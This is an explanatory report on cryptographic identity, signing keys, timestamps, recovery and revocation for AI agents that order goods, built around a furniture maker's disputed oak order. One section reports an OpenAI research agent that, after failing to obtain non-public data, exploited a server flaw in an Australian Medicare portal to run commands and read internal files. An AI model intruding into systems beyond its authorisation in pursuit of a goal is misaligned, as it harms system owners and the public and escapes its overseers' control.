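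This arrangement strengthens the record but doesn't prove that the recorded event took place. If an entry shows a $40,000 payment, the attestation is evidence that approved software wrote the entry, but showing that the money moved takes something like a signed receipt from the bank. The best evidence about an action often comes from someone else involved in it. In the oak dispute, a carrier's delivery note might persuade the judge more than any attestation, and the merchant hardly needs the signature if the furniture maker unloaded the oak and started cutting it.

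### A backdated order

Suppose the merchant presents a signed oak order dated day 9. The furniture maker has had a break-in, which it says began on day 10, and the certificate authority revoked the agent's certificate on day 12. The furniture maker claims that the intruder signed the order and backdated it.

The signature can't prove when the agent signed an order, because the signer chooses the date. Revoking the certificate doesn't help either, because if the order is backdated to before the revocation, anyone who compares the two dates will conclude that the certificate was still valid when the agent signed.

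The furniture maker could also be lying. A company that regrets an order it placed on day 9 can stage a break-in on day 10 and blame the intruder for the order.

A trusted timestamp narrows the dispute by proving that the signed order existed by a certain time. When the order arrives, the merchant hashes it together with its signature and sends the hash to a timestamping authority. The authority signs the hash and the current time without seeing the order.

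| Timestamp on the order | What it establishes | What the parties can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about when somebody signed the order | Whether the intruder signed it and backdated it |
| Day 9 | The signature existed before the reported break-in | Whether the break-in really began on day 10 |
| Day 11 | The signature existed before the revocation, but possibly not before the break-in | Who signed, and who bears the loss when the merchant had no warning |
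| Day 13 | The signature existed by the day after the revocation | Whether the merchant has other evidence of an earlier date, since it could have seen the revocation |

A timestamp gives only the latest possible time of signing. A fresh challenge, which Ganesan's design includes in every signed order, can give the earliest. If the merchant issued the challenge at 2:10 a.m. on day 9 and obtained the timestamp at 2:15, the signature was made in those five minutes. But the judge would have only the merchant's word for when it issued the challenge. The order could instead include the newest root hash from a public transparency log, which nobody could have known in advance.

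The date of the break-in is harder to establish. The X.509 format lets a certificate authority publish the date when a key was suspected to have been compromised, but the authority usually relies on the key owner's report. If the furniture maker revises its estimate from day 10 to day 8, the merchant's day 9 timestamp becomes much weaker evidence that the signature came before the break-in. The merchant should then ask for an independent investigator's evidence about the intrusion.

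With a non-exportable key, an intruder can sign only while able to reach the chip, in this case from day 10 to day 12. A thief who had copied the key could go on backdating orders indefinitely.

The merchant should timestamp the attestation as well as the order. The merchant knew that the attestation was fresh because its verifier had just generated the challenge, but a judge needs separate evidence of the date. The date also matters if researchers later break that type of hardware, because an attestation made before the attack became public is stronger evidence than one made afterwards, although someone could have used the attack secretly before then. The merchant also has to keep the source code for the measured software, along with the certificates and revocation information from the day of the order.

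### An agent that needed no signature

All of this depends on the service requesting a signature. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that didn't request one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from a health statistics agency and failed. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". It read parts of internal program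 files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

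A hardware-bound key would have produced no evidence here. The portal's public page accepted requests from anyone, so the agent had no reason to sign what it sent, even if it had an unbreakable key for other purposes. The portal's operators could have required a signature from every visitor, but that would have defeated the purpose of publishing statistics. Even then, the agent might have bypassed the check, because it got in through a flaw in the server.

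OpenAI did not deny that its agent was responsible. Outsiders can't easily check the company's account of what the agent did, including its statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, which shows that such an intrusion was possible but not what the agent took. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government ran a rapid review and published 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not release the findings.

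A log like the one Keita and Homan describe would have been more useful than a signature on each request. If it had covered every outgoing network request, and OpenAI had registered its latest link with an outside service in June, Australian investigators could have checked in September that nobody had since removed or altered an entry. They would still have had to trust that OpenAI's recorder had captured everything. The log also would not have revealed the breach sooner unless somebody read it, and OpenAI took almost two months to find the run among billions.

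The government has accepted the recommendations, which include mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned AI behaviour, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that notification is currently voluntary. A reporting duty would have dealt with the 83 days more directly than any signature scheme, but it relies on the company to find the incident and describe it accurately.

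### Whom the order binds

Even if it proves beyond doubt that agent instance 217 signed the oak order, the merchant still needs a person or company to invoice.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this step identity binding, which means authenticating a legal person's identity and then linking that identity to an agent, one of its instances or its actions. The paper compares it to car registration, which connects a vehicle with a person. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action. Identity binding doesn't settle who is to blame, since the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer might each bear some responsibility. For the oak order, the binding could be evidence that the agent made a contract on the furniture maker's behalf.

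*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists an owner disowning an agent's actions among the main threats to an agent identity system. To counter this, it proposes a signed delegation that ties the agent's actions to a human for a limited time. The design leaves out trusted hardware so that it will work on more machines.

Leaving out the hardware is less of a weakness when the key's owner has agreed in advance to pay for orders signed with it. Suppose the furniture maker signs a promise to pay for every order signed under the public key P, up to $50,000, until December. The merchant then doesn't have to prove that no thief had a copy of x or that no engineer could reach it, because the furniture maker has accepted those risks. The hardware still matters, but mainly to protect the furniture maker, which will lose money if somebody else uses the key.

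American law on bank transfers works similarly. If a bank and a business customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by a payment order that passes the procedure, even if nobody authorised it. The customer can avoid this by proving that the fraud did not come through its own staff, systems or a source it controlled. A customer whose key can't leave its own chip would find that hard to prove.

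The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. States have to enact it before it binds anyone. Under the model law, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Without an agreed procedure, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, here the furniture maker. An unexpected result is not enough to avoid attribution.

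Under the model law, the merchant also can't rely on the order from the planted invoice if the furniture maker could not reasonably have expected it and the merchant knew, or should have known, that the furniture maker did not expect it. A merchant who hid the text in the invoice would therefore lose. An honest merchant would probably win, unless the order was so strange that the merchant should have asked about it. These rules make premise 4 less important to an honest merchant, but they don't replace premises 1 to 3, because an order that a thief signs on a laptop is not an action of the furniture maker's system.

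### Whether an unreachable key is under the company's control

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, only a natural person can create an electronic signature, while a company creates an electronic seal. An AI agent is neither, so an order signed with its key, which no human can use, could at most carry the seal of the company on the key's certificate.

Under eIDAS, a court may not reject a seal merely because it is electronic. A qualified seal also carries a legal presumption that the data is intact and came from the company named. It requires a certificate from a supervised provider and a device certified by an official body. A TPM or TEE doesn't meet this standard just because its keys can't be exported. The law also presumes that the time on a qualified timestamp is accurate and, since a 2024 revision, that entries in a qualified electronic ledger are in the correct order. The merchant could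 therefore have strong legal support for the time of the oak order and its place in a log, even if the agent's own key had none. These presumptions don't settle whether there was a contract, which eIDAS leaves to other law.

To count as "advanced", the level below qualified, a seal must come from a key that the company can, with a high level of confidence, use under its control. The equivalent rule for a person's signature requires sole control. If the agent has exclusive control of its key, the furniture maker can't blame an engineer, but it could argue that it never controlled the key itself.

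This argument is plausible if control means that somebody at the company can decide on each seal. But companies already seal invoices automatically in large batches without anyone reading each one. It makes more sense to say that a company controls a key if it decides what the key is for, limits its use and can stop it. By that test, the furniture maker controls its agent's key if its manager signed the mandate and can withdraw it. The case for control is weaker if the software firm writes the limits and only the software firm can stop the agent. eIDAS doesn't say how its test applies to an agent, so the merchant would be taking a risk by relying on either reading.

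The merchant can largely avoid the question by asking the furniture maker to seal the mandate with an ordinary company key that the furniture maker's staff control. The mandate would name the agent's public key and state that the company accepts orders signed under it, within the limits. The furniture maker's legal commitment then rests on a key that is clearly its own, and the agent's key is needed only to identify which orders the commitment covers.

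## Loss, migration and recovery

Suppose a fire destroys the furniture maker's server, including the chip that held the agent's key, x. Because the key was non-exportable, nobody has a copy, and the agent can't order anything. The furniture maker wants to get it working again quickly, but a thief could also tell the merchant that the agent has lost its key and now uses a new one. Any process that restores a lost key, or transfers its identity to a new key, may also let someone else take the identity. A designer can slow the process down or require more people to approve it, but some risk remains as long as the process exists.

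### What the owner needs to recover

The fire may have cost the furniture maker four different things:

- The key: the private number x.
- The identity: the agent's standing with other parties, such as its certificate and its record of paid invoices.
- The memory: the agent's saved history, usually in encrypted files.
- The assets and accounts: whatever x or the agent's passwords control, such as a cryptocurrency wallet.

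Past signatures can still be verified after the fire, because the merchant checks them with the public key P. The identity can continue under a new key if the certificate authority and the merchant accept one. The memory can be restored only from a backup that somebody can decrypt, which rules out one sealed to the burnt processor. A bank would restore access to an account after checking the company's papers, but money in an ordinary wallet controlled by x cannot be recovered.

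An agent that only signs orders therefore doesn't need its old key back. It can use a new key with its old identity, and premise 1 still holds because no key was copied. The need to copy keys arises mainly with memory and wallets, which depend on one particular secret. The furniture maker can reduce that need by signing orders with a non-exportable key and encrypting the memory with a separate, backed-up key. An old backup may still omit the latest orders, which is the rollback problem again.

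### Re-enrolment under a new key

In Drake's registry, the furniture maker has to prepare for the fire by enrolling a second device, for instance a USB security key that it keeps in a safe. The agent's existing device signs to approve the addition. After the fire, recovery takes three steps:

1. The security key signs a challenge to prove control of the identity.
2. The new server's TPM goes through the normal enrolment.
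3. The registrar disables the burnt TPM and attaches the new one to the identity.

The agent keeps its name and reputation unless the burnt TPM was its only device, in which case nobody can recover the identity. Drake chose this rule because otherwise an attacker could claim to have lost the device and enrol a different one.

The procedure requires a signature from only one active device, so a thief who takes the security key and knows its PIN could enrol a new machine and have the real server disabled. Each backup device reduces the risk of losing access but gives thieves another target. Drake also describes an optional test in which the TPM and the security key sign the same challenge within 365 milliseconds, to show that they are near each other. A message can cross an ocean and return in that time, so the test is stronger evidence that the devices are cooperating than that they are in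 the same room.

An ordinary certificate authority may instead accept a phone call or a letter from a director. The furniture maker can then recover without a backup device, but so can anyone who successfully impersonates the director.

Re-enrolment depends on the registrar or authority and on whoever keeps the backup devices. Old orders remain valid under the old key, and the merchant needs a dated record linking that key to the new one. Ganesan uses the same approach for planned moves. An agent moving from a laptop to the cloud gets a new key under a narrower mandate instead of a copy of the old key.

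### A successor key signed in advance

The owner can also name the next key before anything goes wrong. Trust over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, a specification from an industry group for digital identity, calls this pre-rotation. It works as follows:

1. The furniture maker creates two key pairs. It publishes a statement, signed with the first private key, that contains the first public key and a hash of the second.
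2. The agent signs orders with the first key. The second stays unused on another device.
3. If the agent loses the first key, the holder of the second publishes its public half and signs a new statement with it. This statement includes a hash of a third key.
4. Anyone can hash the newly published key and check that it matches the earlier commitment.

A thief who has the first key can sign orders until it is replaced, but can't choose the next key. No certificate authority has to decide which claimant is the real owner.

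KERI also relies on independent watchers, which keep the first version they receive of each statement and reject later ones. Someone who steals an old key years afterwards can't rewrite the history the watchers already hold. This protects a signed order from backdating only if the furniture maker entered its hash in that history.

The unused successor key is the weak point. Anyone who steals it before the owner uses it can name the key that follows, and the watchers will then reject the real owner's statement because it came later. Trust over IP acknowledges that this may be irreversible. One defence is to require several successor keys together. Another is to delegate the agent's identity from the company's own, so that the company must also approve every change and can undo a fraudulent one.

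KERI lets different parties hold the signing key and the successor key, and Trust over IP's *KERI V1.1* (2026) retains this arrangement. This suits the furniture maker well. The chip would hold the signing key, and the directors would keep the successor key in a safe. They could replace the agent's key at any time, but only by publishing a change that the merchant can see. They would still not have signed any order made under the old key. However, the successor key needs its own attestation, because the commitment doesn't show whether the new key is in hardware.

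### Encrypted backup between HSMs

With HSMs, the furniture maker can keep the same key. In a typical procedure, administrators load the same wrapping key into two HSMs of the same make. Each administrator contributes part of it from a smart card, so no single person knows the whole key. The first HSM encrypts x with the wrapping key and outputs a file, which the administrators store. After the fire, the second HSM decrypts the file internally and starts signing with x.

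Old and new signatures verify under the same public key P, so the merchant doesn't have to do anything. But the merchant can't tell which HSM signed an order, or whether a third HSM exists. It has to trust the manufacturer and any group of cardholders large enough to set up another device.

TPM designers considered something similar early on. In *Secure Data Management in Trusted Computing* (2005), Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues described an optional function that encrypted a TPM's root storage key to the chip's manufacturer, which could load it into a replacement. They knew of no TPM that implemented it. They also objected that the manufacturer could charge a high price after a failure, and that the owner could not recover the key if the manufacturer had gone out of business. Both objections apply to any backup that only one company's devices can read.

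### Key services that recognise approved software

dstack, the software that TEE_HEE ran on, can manage keys in two ways. In local mode, each key stays sealed to one TEE. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* recommends this for development, testing and single-machine deployments, because several instances cannot share the keys. Larger deployments use the external key service, which makes recovery almost automatic:

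1. A replacement machine starts the agent's software and sends an attestation report.
2. The service compares the measurement with the approved list in a smart contract.
3. It recomputes the agent's signing key from its own root key and the application's identifier, and sends it to the machine.
4. It does the same for the key that encrypts the agent's files, so the new machine can read a backup of its memory.

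Lit Protocol, which manages cryptographic keys for other applications, protects its own root keys this way. Its *On-Chain KMS* explains that the company can't change the approved list on its own.

The key service, the people who approve software and the attestation hardware all have to be trustworthy. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could claim to be running the approved software and receive a working copy of x, and checking the measurement alone would not prevent this. Zhou and colleagues also let the contract list the machines that may receive keys, so the attacker would have to forge a report from one of those machines.

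Phala's *Key Management Protocol* assumes that some TEEs will fail. It regularly replaces the keys it sends out and excludes a suspect machine by withholding the next key. The machine then can't read anything encrypted with the new key. Withholding keys works less well for signatures, because a compromised machine can keep using the last signing key it received until the merchant stops accepting the matching public key.

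If the root key may have leaked, the service can replace it. Zhou and colleagues allow a handover period in which both root keys work, so that applications can re-encrypt their data. The service then destroys the old key. But anyone who copied the old key can still recompute the signing keys of every agent that depended on it. Any signature from these agents that lacks an independent timestamp therefore becomes doubtful, even if the agent's machine was not attacked.

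### Threshold signing

A threshold scheme divides the power to sign among several devices and requires only some of them. For a two-of-three scheme, choose a random number a and give the devices these shares of x:

d₁ = x + a, d₂ = x + 2a, d₃ = x + 3a

The numbers wrap around at a fixed large value, as in other signature arithmetic. One share reveals nothing about x because a is random, but any two shares determine x. For example, 2d₁ − d₂ = x.

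The devices can sign without combining their shares. They divide the fresh secret k in the same way, into k₁, k₂ and k₃, and each device i computes sᵢ = kᵢ + edᵢ. Anyone can then combine two of the results:

2s₁ − s₂ = k + ex = s

This is the ordinary signature, and the merchant checks it in the usual way. The devices can also create the shares together, so x never exists in one place. Real protocols such as FROST add steps to stop a dishonest device from manipulating k.

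If one device burns, the other two can create a share for its replacement, and P stays the same. The furniture maker has to trust that no attacker controls two of the devices. Old signatures remain valid, but they don't reveal which two devices took part. Each device should also check for itself that the order fits the mandate, because the scheme can't stop a planted order if all three sign whatever the agent's server sends them.

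Many security chips can produce only complete signatures, so a simpler version gives three chips separate non-exportable keys and has the merchant require signatures from any two. KERI supports such rules and also lets keys have different weights. In one of its examples, three main keys have a weight of a half each, two reserve keys have a weight of a quarter each, and the weights of the keys that sign must total at least one. Two main keys are enough, as are one main key and both reserves. An escrow company could hold the reserve keys and use them only in an emergency.

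### A worked comparison

The benefit of these arrangements depends on how often devices fail and how often attackers compromise them. In an invented example, each device has a 2% chance of loss and a 1% chance of compromise each year, all these events are independent, and nobody replaces a device during the year.

| Arrangement | Chance that the owner can no longer sign | Chance that an attacker can sign |
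|---|---|---|
| One device | 2% | 1% |
| Three full replicas | 0.0008% | about 3% |
| Two-of-three threshold | about 0.12% | about 0.03% |

If each of the three devices independently has a 0.02 probability of failing and a 0.01 probability of being compromised, the two schemes can be compared directly. With replicas, the owner is locked out only if all three devices fail, which has probability 0.02³ = 0.000008, but an attacker needs to compromise only one, which has probability 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297. With the threshold scheme, lockout and compromise each require at least two devices. The probability of lockout is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, and the probability of compromise is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

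Replicas therefore make loss 2,500 times less likely but triple the risk of theft. This could be a good tradeoff for a key that only encrypts backups, but a poor one for a key whose signatures are supposed to show that a thief didn't make them. The threshold scheme lowers both risks.

Replacing the shares regularly would lower the risk of theft further. The key service of Zhou and colleagues can do this for its root key by giving the servers new shares of the same key, which can't be combined with old ones. If the furniture maker's devices did this every month, and each replacement also removed any intruder, an attacker would have to break into two devices in the same month. The yearly chance of compromise would fall from 0.03% to about 0.0025%.

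All of these figures assume that devices are lost or compromised independently. If there is also a 0.5% chance each year that somebody exploits a hardware flaw common to all three devices, the threshold scheme's risk of compromise rises to about 0.53%. If the devices come from three makers, each with its own independent 0.5% risk, the scheme's risk is about 0.07%. Even this may be optimistic, since TEE.fail used one technique against both Intel and AMD. A single fire could also destroy all three devices if they are in one building, and one bad update can disable all of them.

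### Timed release in TEE_HEE

TEE_HEE's developers programmed it to print the account credentials to a debug log seven days after launch. According to Nous Research, the administrator could then recover the account or pass it to another AI.

For the first week, followers had to trust the code and its clock, because an administrator who could move the clock forward could obtain the credentials early. After that, they had to trust everyone who had read the log. Posts from the first week would still be useful as evidence, since X records when each post appeared. A later post could have come from the agent or from the administrator. The launch-day attestation would still verify, so a follower who didn't know the credentials had been released could mistake it for current evidence. An attestation of exclusive control should state when that control ends.

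The timed release also could not have helped if the agent's only machine had burned on day three. Nobody would have had the new password, and the developers had deliberately chosen an email account with no recovery option. The plan covered only the account credentials. The wallet's private key was never supposed to leave the TEE, so the wallet's money could have been lost with the machine. Timed release is a reasonable way to end an experiment or regain control of a faulty agent, but a business that needs to survive the loss of a machine also needs a backup.

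### How passkeys became portable

The same conflict arose with passkeys, which had far more users. The hardware security keys that preceded them kept each private key on one device, and websites advised people to register a second device. Many people had only a phone. If they lost it, they had to regain each account by email or text message, which gave attackers an easier route than the security key.

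The passkeys that Apple and Google introduced to the public in 2022 sync between a person's devices through an encrypted cloud account. The companies say they can't read the keys. But an attacker who takes over the account and passes its recovery checks may be able to add a new phone and receive every passkey. Apple's HSMs limit guessing by destroying the recovery record after ten wrong passcodes.

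Syncing was probably the right choice for everyday logins, where phishing and forgotten passwords are common, but it weakened the tie between a passkey and one device. NIST accepts synced passkeys at its middle level of assurance but requires a non-exportable key at the highest. The passkey standard now includes two signed flags that show a website whether a passkey can be backed up and whether it currently is. An agent's certificate should include the same information, so that a merchant doesn't mistake a portable key for one tied to a chip.

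If the furniture maker's manager uses a synced passkey, someone who takes over the manager's cloud account could approve the $40,000 oak order. Ganesan recommends device-bound passkeys for approvers. A second manager should then also have authority to sign, because losing the phone that holds the only passkey could leave no one able to renew the agent's mandate.

Agents may need key syncing less than people do. The furniture maker's agent deals with a handful of suppliers, and registering a new key with each might take an afternoon. Demand for syncing is stronger among companies that run many agents on rented servers. Phala's advice to keep local keys for testing and small deployments suggests that agent keys could become portable for much the same reason passkeys did.

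### Updates that lock an agent out

An agent can lose the use of its key even if the chip still works. A TPM can be set to sign only when its boot registers have certain values. A new kernel changes those values, so the TPM stops signing. wolfSSL's *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* (2026) gives the example of a secret that the TPM will no longer release after an operating system update. Security patches can have the same effect, so a company may have to choose between leaving a known flaw unpatched and locking out its agent.

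Ordinary computers have the same problem. Microsoft's *Prompted for BitLocker recovery key after installing updates to Surface UEFI* deals with machines that prompt for a recovery key after a firmware update. The owner can suspend BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, before the update and resume it afterwards. BitLocker can offer a recovery key because the computer can store the disk's encryption key in two forms, one protected by the TPM and the other by a number the owner writes down, whereas a non-exportable signing key has no such second form.

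Kühn and colleagues proposed an update manager for encrypted data. Before the update, it calculates the new measurements, decrypts the data under the old ones and seals it again for the new ones. It has to recover safely if the power fails halfway. An independent party also has to certify that the new software is as secure as the old, since otherwise anyone could use a malicious update to open the data.

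This doesn't work for a TPM signing key, because the policy is part of the key's name and nobody can edit it. The owner has to create the key with a policy that accepts any measurements approved by a separate authorising key. Before each update, the holder of the authorising key signs the new measurements. The holder can also approve malicious software, so premise 3 fails if an engineer at the software firm has the authorising key.

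With dstack, somebody must register a new version's measurement on the blockchain before the key service will recognise it. In its instructions for key servers, Phala assumes that the old measurements stay registered so that an administrator can go back if the update fails. This is useful for a day or two, but if the old version has a serious flaw, leaving its measurement registered lets an attacker start that version and receive the same keys. A careful operator would test the update on one machine, move the others, and then remove the old measurement on a fixed date.

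### Revocation when somebody or something disappears

If a burglar steals the server and can get past its login, the chip may keep signing. The furniture maker has to tell the certificate authority, and the merchant has to receive the authority's revocation. The right to revoke can't depend on x alone, because x is in the stolen server. But if a single phone call is enough, a competitor could shut the agent down. A wrongful revocation does less harm than a wrongful replacement, so the authority can reasonably accept weaker proof for revoking a key than for issuing a new one.

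Some revocations are automatic in Ganesan's design. A merchant revokes a key if its signature counter fails to increase, and the authenticator destroys its keys when the company's login system reports a revocation. Automatic revocation stops a compromised agent quickly, but anyone who can send a false report can destroy uncompromised keys, so the company needs a tested way to re-enrol.

A manufacturer's root certificate can also fail, for instance if a thief copies its private key. In Drake's registry, a central authority would remove the manufacturer from the list of trusted hardware. This would stop new enrolments with that hardware, but somebody would still have to decide what happens to the agents already using it. An agent's old key can't safely approve its own replacement, because the merchant no longer knows whether the old key was ever in a chip. An agent that had already enrolled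 a device from another maker could use that device instead. For earlier orders, the merchant would rely on attestations with timestamps from before the failure.

If the furniture maker goes bankrupt, its agent may keep running on a rented server and ordering oak, with nobody left to revoke its credentials. Credentials without an expiry date, such as those Nguyen-Huu and colleagues propose, are risky because the software can keep working properly after the company has gone. A mandate that a manager must renew every month would limit the damage. Registrars can close too, so Drake requires each one to have insurance or a financial bond that covers its closure, and requires registry operators to deposit daily copies of their records with a third party.

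### How a merchant should treat a successor

The merchant receives an order signed with a new key, along with a message saying that the old server burned down. How much the merchant should believe this depends on the evidence for the change. A commitment published a year ago is strong evidence. A statement signed with the old key on the day of the change is weaker, because a thief with access to the chip could have produced it. An unsigned email is almost no evidence, and the merchant should call the furniture maker on a number it already had.

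The merchant should also check which parts of the earlier record still apply. The furniture maker's payment record belongs to the company, so it still applies if the company has put its own seal on a new mandate. The agent's record of sensible orders is less useful if the new server runs a different model or the agent's memory has been lost. Drake applies a similar idea when an identity moves between parts of the registry. The old and new entries link to each other, and reputation services carry the record over but give it less weight.

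A waiting period gives the real owner time to object. The merchant could notify every contact it has for the furniture maker and limit the new key to orders of up to $2,000 for two weeks. An honest furniture maker can still buy glue and screws, and a manager can place urgent oak orders directly. A thief would have to stay unnoticed for the whole period to gain much. The merchant should stop accepting the old key as soon as it accepts the new one, but keep the old certificate, attestation and timestamps for as long as anyone might dispute an order signed with the old key.
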